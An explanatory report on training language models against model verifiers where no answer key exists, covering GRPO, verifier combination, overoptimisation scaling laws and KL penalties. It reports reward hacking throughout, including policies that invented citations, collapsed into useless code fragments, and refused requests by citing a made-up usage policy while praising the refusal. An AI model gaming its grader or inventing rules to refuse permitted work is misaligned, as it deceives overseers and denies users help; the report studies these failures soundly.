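# How far reinforcement learning against tool-using model verifiers can go in domains without ground truth

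## Training a model against another model's judgement

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an attempt, something assigns that attempt a number (the reward), and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where, unlike in most work, a program can check whether an answer is right with little computation and almost no errors.

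Nobody has a program that can reliably grade a legal memo, a treatment plan or an essay. The usual substitute is a second language model that grades the answer. The grader makes mistakes, so the model in training can raise its score either by answering better or by finding answers that the grader overrates. This report is about how far training can go before the score rises mainly through overrated answers, and whether training can go further if the grader has more computing time, a search engine and the ability to run code.

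### The training loop

The language model in training is the *policy*, and the model that grades it is the *verifier*. In each round the policy receives a new prompt and writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The verifier scores every answer, and an update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used eight answers per prompt and trained for up to 1,200 updates, which took about 120 hours. When their verifier wrote out its reasoning before scoring, they gave it four machines with eight graphics processors each, as many as they used to train the policy.

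Many of these experiments use an update rule called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. Older methods train an extra network, typically as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with its siblings, as DeepSeek sets out in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

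$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

Take four answers to one prompt, with scores of 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6, so the differences from it are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 6; dividing by four and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 1.22. The advantages are therefore 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The first answer becomes likelier, the last two less likely, and the second contributes no push at all. (The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four gives 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71.)

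Only score differences within a group affect the update. A verifier that scores every answer two points too high does no harm, because the mean also rises by two points. Errors do damage when they favour one answer over another to the same prompt. Suppose the answer that scored 8 came out ahead because of an invented citation that the verifier did not look up. Its advantage is still 1.63, so the update makes invented citations more common.

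Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, nearly as strong a push as before, although the gap between best and worst has shrunk from three points to a fifth of a point. If that gap is noise in the verifier, the policy trains on noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect for right-or-wrong rewards when nearly all the answers to a question are correct, or nearly all wrong, because the standard deviation is then small and the advantages are large. Some researchers leave the division out for this reason, but that gives less weight to hard questions where only a few attempts succeed, and the policy may have the most to learn from those.

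The full GRPO objective limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. It can also include a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues turned the penalty off by default because they saw no benefit from it. Without the penalty, each update is still small, but nothing in the objective limits how far the policy can move over a whole run, and the verifier's scores determine the direction.

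### What can supply the reward

The most dependable rewards come from exact checks. A program compares a final number with an answer key, runs code against tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step mechanically. Kyars groups these under the field's usual name, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in *What is RLVR?*. Exact checks can miss errors, since code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, but a confident tone does not affect their results.

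Answers are harder to match against a key when they are written as sentences. Li, Li and colleagues, in *VerifyBench*, attribute this to the length, variety and nuance of the responses. To handle such answers, a *reference-based verifier* uses a language model to judge whether the policy's answer means the same as a reference answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tested this approach on university exam questions with expert-written answers, covering medicine, law, economics and dozens of other subjects. Their verifier received the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and output 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. They could use this output as the reward or replace it with a "soft" reward, the verifier's probability of outputting 1 divided by its combined probability of outputting 0 or 1.

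The gains were large. In one set of runs, the policy answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training, 24.2% after training with exact matching, and 31.2% after training with soft rewards from a seven-billion-parameter verifier. The model that graded the test answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had also labelled the training data for the smaller verifier, so the two may make the same errors. Su and colleagues checked the larger model against human annotators on 500 cases and found strong agreement, so shared errors are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

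Where reference answers exist, a verifier may not be necessary. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* presents a method that raises the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer, partly because model verifiers can be exploited. Its reported results match or beat training with a model verifier. Both approaches extend exact checking to answers whose wording can vary, but neither covers questions that have no reference answer.

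In the harder case, the verifier is given only the prompt and the answer. An older kind of verifier is the *learned reward model*, which developers train on comparisons between answers to score a new answer directly. A newer kind is a general language model instructed to grade answers. It is called a *reasoning verifier* if it writes out a chain of reasoning before grading, and a *tool-using verifier* if it can run code, search documents or inspect files. All of these verifiers are *reference-free*, so their standard for a good answer comes entirely from their training, their instructions and whatever they find while grading.

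### Why some domains have no answer key

An *unverifiable domain* is a kind of task whose answers can't be checked both easily and reliably during training. The term covers three different situations, and a stronger verifier helps more in some than in others.

Some questions have a right answer, or close to one, but establishing it takes a lot of expert work. For example, a panel of specialists with a patient's records and the trial literature could usually get close to determining whether a recommended drug is right for a patient with two other conditions. They could not do this at the scale of training. Liu and colleagues had about 117,000 prompts for their policies, so a single pass with eight answers per prompt comes to more than 900,000 answers. Research mathematics has the same problem when proofs are written in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents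 the company's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

In other tasks, the outcome is known only later. A forecast of next year's inflation can't be checked this week, and the value of a research plan becomes clear only after someone carries it out. For forecasts, developers can avoid the wait by training on old questions whose outcomes are already known, provided the policy hasn't read about those outcomes. This works much less well for research plans, because nobody has carried out most of the plans a policy might propose.

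Sometimes quality is partly a matter of judgement. Two careful readers can agree on every fact in an essay and still disagree about whether it is any good, and the same goes for a moral argument. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI researchers said that people reach consensus on a proof more easily than on a poem. Many practical tasks combine things a program can check with things people have to judge. The Information, a technology news site, gave the example of asking a model for a three-dimensional Tetris game. A program can check that the code runs, but many designs are acceptable, and the player decides how good the controls feel.

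### A grader with more resources than the policy

The central proposal is to approximate an ideal grader, which would score every answer accurately, with a language model that has more computation, information and tools than the policy had. Suppose the policy writes a medical recommendation from memory in a few hundred words. The verifier then gets the finished text, ten times the computation, a search engine and a way to run calculations. It can look up any trial the recommendation cites and redo any dose calculation. The same model could fill both roles, because the verifier's advantage would come from its extra resources and from starting with a finished answer, which is often easier to check than to produce.

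This idea drew wide attention in the summer of 2025 through press reports about OpenAI. On 4 August, The Information published a newsletter by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew headlined "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon". The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, a second-hand account of The Information's reporting, describes the universal verifier as a system that automatically rates the quality of a model's responses, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also reports that OpenAI used the verifier for the experimental model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students.

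The most important detail here, that the verifier stands in for an all-knowing grader and has extra computation, information and tools, has even weaker support. It comes from a forum commenter's interpretation of summaries of the paywalled article, and the commenter acknowledged that the journalists might have misunderstood what they were reporting.

OpenAI's researchers have discussed their aim much more openly than their method. In a July 2025 thread reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei wrote that progress on multi-page proofs meant going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". His colleague Noam Brown, in a post Willison quoted on his weblog, credited new general-purpose techniques for hard-to-verify tasks. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that early improvement on such tasks had convinced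 the team to continue, and Brown declined to go into much detail about how they had several agents work in parallel.

Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, gave a later account in a 2026 interview that thetranscriptdesk published as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He said that the company had taken algorithms built for verifiable rewards and applied them to the "messy real world", where it now optimises for usefulness to users. It is unclear from this statement what produces the reward, which could be a tool-using verifier, expert references, data from users or some combination.

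The olympiad result is also narrower evidence than the word "universal" suggests. A proof written in prose is either correct or not, though checking it takes expert work. OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists to grade each of the model's proofs, and their verdicts were unanimous every time. The result leaves open whether the training method would work on essays, where experts don't agree so consistently.

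### What counts as a scaling limit

*Proxy reward* is the score that the training verifier gives and the policy is trained to raise. *Gold reward* is the true quality of the answers, or the stronger measurement that an experiment uses in its place. *Exploitation*, also known as reward hacking, is a rise in proxy reward that comes from the verifier's errors rather than from better answers.

The *scaling limit* is the amount of optimisation after which more training still raises proxy reward but no longer raises gold reward. Suppose that after 400 updates the verifier's average score is 6.5 and a panel of experts gives the same answers an average of 6.0. After 800 updates the verifier's average is 8.0 and the experts' is still 6.0. The limit for that policy and that verifier is at or before 400 updates, and the 1.5-point rise in the verifier's score after that came from exploitation. If both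 scores had levelled off together, the cause would be something other than exploitation, perhaps the policy's own ability, and a better verifier might make no difference.

Finding the limit requires a reliable gold reward. Liu and colleagues used scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When they trained policies against verifiers that scored without reasoning, the proxy reward kept climbing while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall, which is overoptimisation. Against reasoning verifiers, gpt-oss-120b's scores climbed very high. But when the researchers read the answers, they found policies that refused the request, cited a made-up usage policy as grounds and then praised the refusal. These runs had gone past the limit by any sensible human standard, and the gold reward did not detect it. For this reason, most controlled experiments use mathematics as a stand-in for unverifiable domains,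 since a made-up policy cannot change whether an answer matches the key. However, their results apply to medicine or essay writing only by analogy.

A better verifier can allow training to go further in some cases. If the policy earns reward by inventing citations, a verifier with a search engine can catch them, and training can continue until the policy learns to exploit some other error. Where the truth can be found with enough effort, giving the verifier more resources should in principle bring its scores closer to the truth. Experiments are needed to measure how much further training can then go and what resources that requires.

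Other limits remain however good the verifier becomes. A verifier grading a forecast of next year's inflation cannot look up the answer. It can check the arithmetic, the base rates and the sources, but beyond that it can only reward what good forecasts usually look like, which a policy can learn to imitate without forecasting any better. With moral arguments, a verifier that perfectly reproduced the average verdict of a particular panel would train the policy to satisfy that panel. A different panel might mark the same arguments down, and more computation would not settle which panel to use.

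## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

The case for a better-equipped verifier depends on many answers being easier to check than to produce. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a hard grid can take an hour of trial and error, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute or two by confirming that no row, column or box repeats a digit.

The gap between producing an answer and checking it is even larger in formal mathematics. Finding a proof can take years, but once someone has written it out in full for a proof checker such as Lean, a computer can routinely check it.

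Essays are often harder to check than to write. A writer can produce a sentence with three statistics in under a minute, and a careful reader may need an hour to trace them. Jason Wei discusses both kinds of task, those that are easier to check than to do and those that are harder, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, a widely read post from July 2025. His "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. NOTA6 (2026) lists his five conditions for easy verification in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese-language summary of the post. The task needs an objective truth about which answers are right, a check that takes seconds, and a way to check many answers at once. The verdicts must also track real quality closely (low noise), and the reward must be continuous, so that it ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them.

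A language model used as a verifier meets three of these conditions on almost any task, because it is fairly quick, runs in parallel, and can give graded scores. It can't supply an objective truth where there is none. Whether it meets the low-noise condition depends on the task and on which answers it grades.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the asymmetry a formal definition, the *generation-verification gap*. For a policy $f$ and a verifier $g$,

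$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average true quality of the policy's answers, $\hat{u}_g$ is the verifier's score, and $w$ turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for scores of at least 8 and 0 for the rest. $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the distribution of the policy's answers after this reweighting, and the gap is the resulting improvement in average true quality.

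Suppose a policy answers a question 100 times and gets it right 40 times. The verifier accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for all answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. Here that is 20 divided by 60, or one third. The gap is zero if the verifier accepts every answer. It is also zero if the policy never produces a right answer, however good the verifier is.

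Song and colleagues had models verify their own answers and found no simple relationship between the results and the difficulty of the task. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgments changed this by less than one percentage point. They had expected this, since a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check it against. The sudoku results were more surprising. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller ones gained nothing. A model has to be able to check a grid for filtering to help, even though checking is easy in theory. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in their training text but few checked sudokus.

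*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found more of an asymmetry for facts. Eight open models were taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and they could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. With enough training, the gap usually closed. The two results are compatible, because recognising a correct answer doesn't help with filtering if it never appears among the samples. Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and continued training. The models began giving the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted the old ones too. A verifier that grades medical advice from memory could plausibly make the same mistake by accepting a dose that a newer guideline has replaced.

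### Where a verifier's advantage comes from

A verifier can be better placed than the policy for several quite different reasons, and some of them disappear in unverifiable domains.

The most powerful advantage a verifier can have is a reference answer. *Rethinking Verifiability* treats the reference as privileged information, and separates problems that need one from problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests. Where the truth is hard to establish, as in medicine, experts can write references for a limited set of questions, and developers can hope that what the policy learns carries over to the rest. Outcomes are known for old forecasting questions but not for most research plans. A reference essay is only one good answer, so a verifier that rewards resemblance to it will mark down different essays that are equally good.

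More computation helps a verifier when the prompt and answer contain what it needs to find the error. It can check a proof line by line, although it needs specific training to do this reliably for proofs written in prose. It can't determine whether a forecast will come true. It can find contradictions in an essay, but more reasoning won't settle which of two styles is better.

Outside information helps a verifier most when somebody has already written down the answer, as with a current medical guideline that a search can find. For forecasts, it provides only background until the event happens. For essays and moral arguments, it can be used to check the factual premises but can't settle the judgement. The verifier may also lose some of this advantage if the policy can search too, because both may read the same misleading page.

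Checking can also be easier because the verifier has a narrower question to answer. The policy has to write the whole treatment plan, while the verifier may only have to check whether the plan mentions a known drug interaction. Verifiers have some of this advantage in every domain. Even with an essay, they can check whether the conclusion follows from the third paragraph. But someone has to choose the questions, and an essay can pass every check without being good.

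The remaining advantage a verifier can have is greater skill. A stronger model can grade a weaker one, and Song and colleagues found that the gap between verifying and generating grew with the size of the verifier. It shrank with the size of the generator, because larger generators made mistakes that were harder to spot. For questions that take a lot of time or money to settle, using a stronger verifier works until the policy is itself the best model available. A more skilled forecaster should also be better at judging forecasts, though its judgements are still guesses. In matters of judgement, a verifier's skill can only be defined as agreement with a chosen panel.

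### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several verifiers may work when no single one is good enough. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and language-model verifiers, most of which are unreliable on their own. An unweighted average works poorly because the bad verifiers count as much as the good ones. Giving the better verifiers more weight would fix that, but learning the weights normally requires many answers already marked right or wrong.

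Weaver estimates the weights from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns each score into accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. It then assumes that, once we know whether an answer is right, one verifier's error tells us nothing about another's. Under that assumption, for any two verifiers $i$ and $j$,

$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = p\,a_i a_j + (1-p)\,b_i b_j$$

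where $p$ is the share of right answers, $a_i$ is the chance that verifier $i$ accepts a right answer, and $b_i$ is its false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Weaver can count the left side without knowing any correct answers, and it estimates $p$ from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the data. With many pairs of verifiers there are enough equations to estimate every $a$ and $b$.

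Bayes' rule then combines the votes. Say half of all answers are right. Verifier A accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and verifier B accepts 60% and 50%. If A accepts an answer and B rejects it, an unweighted vote is a tie. With Bayes' rule, the chance that the answer is right is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 78%, because B's vote carries little information.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems. On average, its first answer was right 68.4% of the time, the most common answer 72.2%, and the answer Weaver chose 87.7%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of questions, which is the most that any method of choosing could reach. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the distance to that ceiling the "generation-verification gap", so a smaller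 gap is better. It fell from 19.7 points with the most common answer to 4.2 with Weaver. Under Song's definition, a larger gap is better because it measures the gain over the first answer, which is 19.3 points for Weaver.

These gains are large, and a small model trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of its accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. But the researchers could measure that accuracy only because every question had an answer key, and Weaver only chose among answers that a fixed model had already written. Training would also put the most strain on Weaver's central assumption, that verifiers make errors independently. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw diminishing returns from adding verifiers, which they attributed to shared biases on hard examples. An answer that exploits a shared bias gets votes from many verifiers at once, and Weaver would treat those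 votes as independent evidence.

### When models judge no better than chance

Research proposals are much harder to check, because their value depends on results that nobody has yet and partly on what the reader thinks is important. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them with another researcher. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the same researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, with strong confidence, and the model has to say which one that researcher preferred.

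Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels, where guessing would match 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match 77%. The lowest-scoring model matched about 41%, though with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

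Some of the errors look exploitable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. If such a model supplied the reward, a policy could probably raise its score by sticking closely to the wording of the prompt.

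A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, by the reader's estimate, and the models wrote few words and couldn't search the web. The objection has some merit, because Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, although the other models Baig and colleagues tried didn't improve consistently. So *TASTE* is good evidence against using an unaided model to grade research proposals, but weaker evidence about a verifier that has an hour and can search the web.

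The researchers' disagreements suggest how much such a verifier could fix. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues classified the reasons for disagreement from transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know the relevant earlier work; more time and a search engine should help with both. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would turn out, which only an experiment can settle. A further 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and those disagreements may have no right answer.

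Models do much better when they can see the results of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the experimental computing time of the best human experts to reach the same score. Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between two written proposals, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently be good at research and still be a poor judge of plans it can't test.

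### From easier checking to safe training

Even when checking an answer is easier than producing it, a verifier's high accuracy on a large sample of the policy's answers doesn't show that training against the verifier is safe. That accuracy was measured on ordinary answers, whereas training favours answers that score well, whether or not they are correct.

If one answer in a thousand is wrong but has a quirk that makes the verifier give it top marks, an accuracy test would hardly register the problem, because it lowers the verifier's measured accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But among 4,096 answers, there is a 98% chance that at least one has the quirk, so the highest-scoring answer will nearly always be wrong.

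Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, ran a small experiment of this kind with short computer programs, where running a program reveals its true quality. They compared two ways of picking the best candidate: running the programs, and using a simple learned verifier that looked only at surface features. A randomly chosen program scored 0.08 out of 1. With 2,048 candidates, the programs picked by running them averaged 0.83, and the verifier's picks averaged 0.10. The verifier's picks were better with 512 candidates than with 2,048. In a larger version of the experiment, the quality of its picks levelled off instead of falling.

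They also tested language models as verifiers of ordinary Python code. A weak one became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger one stayed significantly more reliable. Prompting another model to write persuasive answers failed to fool the verifier. But when they searched honestly written answers for the most overrated ones, they found gaps of 0.53 between the verifier's score and the test result, on a scale from 0 to 1. Generating many answers and keeping the high scorers is therefore enough to produce such errors, even when no answer is written to deceive the verifier.

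Song and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they ran knockout tournaments between answers, with a model deciding each match. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before, because a growing share of the surviving answers were ones the verifier had wrongly preferred. They also trained models on the models' own filtered answers, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size they tried. Some correct but rare answers disappeared from the models' output during this training. A gap measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much useful signal the verifier will provide a few rounds later.

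## What optimisation does to an imperfect verifier

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to optimise against a verifier. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. The policy stays the same, so any change in quality comes from the verifier's choice.

### When the errors are only noise

Assume that the proxy reward P and the gold reward G of an answer are jointly Gaussian. Each then follows a bell curve, which we can scale to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation r links the two. Gold reward then splits into a part that the verifier sees and a part that it doesn't:

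$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Here Z is noise that is independent of P. The verifier chooses by P alone, so the chosen answer has the highest P of the group but, on average, a Z of zero. Its expected gold reward is therefore

$$E[G_{\text{chosen}}] = r \cdot E[\max(P_1, \ldots, P_N)]$$

Reddy M and Karmakar prove this result and confirm it by simulation. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

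| N | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward, r = 0.5 | Gain in gold reward, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.54 |

With r = 0.5, half of the apparent improvement isn't real. But gold reward still rises every time N does, so a weak verifier only means that more answers are needed for the same gain. A verifier with r = 0.5 needs about 31 answers to match what a perfect verifier gets from 4.

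This model has no scaling limit. Gold reward falls only if the errors are worse among the top-scoring answers than plain noise would make them. The errors could be heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overratings are rare but not vanishingly rare. They could also be structured, meaning that they correlate with a feature of the answer that the policy can produce more of, such as length or invented citations.

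Real verifiers can do better or worse than the model predicts. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments with short programs, a simple learned verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the truth, but with 4,096 candidates its picks were only 32% as good as a perfect verifier's. A language model grading Python code had a correlation of only 0.12, yet its picks from 32 candidates were 74% as good as a perfect verifier's. (This ratio measures total quality rather than improvement, so even a random pick would score above zero.) Selection depends only on the order of the scores, and a prediction from rank correlation was much closer for the language model, with a median error of about 4%. It was less accurate for the short programs, where the errors depended on features of the program.

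### Fitted curves and their peaks

The best-known measurements of the decline are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human labels, the researchers replaced people with a reward model of six billion parameters and used its scores as the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large one. Then they optimised against each small model and tracked both its score and the gold score.

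They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N this is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 4.5 when N is 256. Writing d for the square root of KL divergence, they found that gold reward followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how strongly the verifier's errors then reduce gold reward. Both depend on the verifier and on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there.

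Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is bd.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, gold reward under best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It would return to its starting level only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. For reinforcement learning, illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4 give a peak gold reward of 1.8 at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20. Reducing b by a quarter, to 0.3, raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to d = 10.3. The KL divergence there is 106, about five times what the policy could reach before gold reward declined with b = 0.4.

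This sensitivity matters because b improved with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every reward model, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly, and b again fell. They think a mostly reflects ordinary noise, as in the Gaussian model, and b mostly reflects failures on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

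Making the policy larger didn't make the decline start earlier. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, although two sizes are limited evidence. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### Later versions of the law

Researchers have since found similar curves elsewhere, but the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but did only about as well as a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-N formula. These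 last two formulas can fit the same data but give very different forecasts beyond its range.

A 2026 analysis connects the limit to the verifier's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, for a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy with a KL budget of K, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

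Once K is well past log M, the comparisons contain no more information for the policy to use, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors. Adding comparisons raises the ceiling in this formula slowly, because the ceiling depends on log M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter.

The experiments fit the theorem well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of up to four billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, although log M itself fit about as well for the smallest reward model. They selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. The theorem also assumes that all the verifier's information about quality comes from the comparisons. A tool-using verifier gets more information while it grades, so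 this ceiling doesn't apply to it directly.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) come closest to repeating the 2022 work with language models as verifiers. They used an unverifiable domain, short stories. Their verifiers compared two new stories from the policy, and an update then made the policy more likely to produce the preferred one. The gold reward came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. They fitted trends for verifier and policy size but no law in KL divergence, because their KL records were incomplete. So there are still no values of a and b for reasoning verifiers, let alone tool-using ones.

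### What a KL penalty can prevent

If optimisation goes wrong when the policy moves too far, an obvious remedy is the KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. If the starting policy gives a certain answer with probability q, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from it, which is 9.2 for an answer that used to appear once in 10,000 attempts. Limiting the divergence to 5 would therefore stop the policy from relying entirely on an exploit that rare, or on an equally rare excellent answer. The penalty helps when the exploits are further from the starting policy than the good answers are, and otherwise it mostly slows learning.

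In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any KL divergence, gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, and only proxy reward was higher with it. They cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of a similar constraint, and the weakest produced the best stories by the gold model's ratings. Gold reward was still improving under the weakest constraint, so those runs had probably not reached their peak, and a tighter constraint only held back useful learning.

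A KL penalty can also fail to prevent a collapse. Reddy M and Karmakar used GRPO with a small, fixed KL penalty to train a small model to write Python. A frozen verifier provided the proxy reward by judging the code's surface features, while test results provided the gold score. The proxy reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The gold score rose to 0.62, then fell to 0.06 as the policy settled on useless fragments about 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). This was a single run against a deliberately crude verifier, but it shows the gold score rising and then collapsing under the kind of training that developers now use.

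Heavy-tailed errors are worse because a policy can exploit them while barely changing. Suppose ordinary answers score around 0, but one in a million has a flaw that makes the verifier give it 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a hundred raises its average score by 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 from the original policy. If instead one answer in ten billion scores 100,000, the policy gets the same gain by giving such answers one time in ten thousand, and the divergence falls to about 0.001. In both cases, the other answers are no better than before. If scores were Gaussian, an answer that scored 1,000 would be so rare that giving it one time in a hundred would require a divergence of about 5,000.

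*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a proxy reward under a KL penalty depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty is loosened. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. For example, an invented citation both raises the verifier's error and lowers the answer's quality.

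They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest scores, on strings that a normal policy would almost never write. Many language-model verifiers score from 1 to 10 or simply accept or reject, and a bounded scale like this rules out the extreme case in the theorem. The policy can still exploit such a verifier if it can repeatedly trigger a flaw that turns a 3 into a 10.

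### When best-of-N keeps improving

Heavy-tailed scores aren't always harmful, since the scores of good answers can have heavy tails too. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-N as a contest between right and wrong answers, which succeeds if the highest-scoring answer is right. That answer usually comes from the group with the higher average score when few answers are sampled, but from the group whose scores extend higher when many are.

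Suppose the scores in each group are Gaussian, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first rises and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

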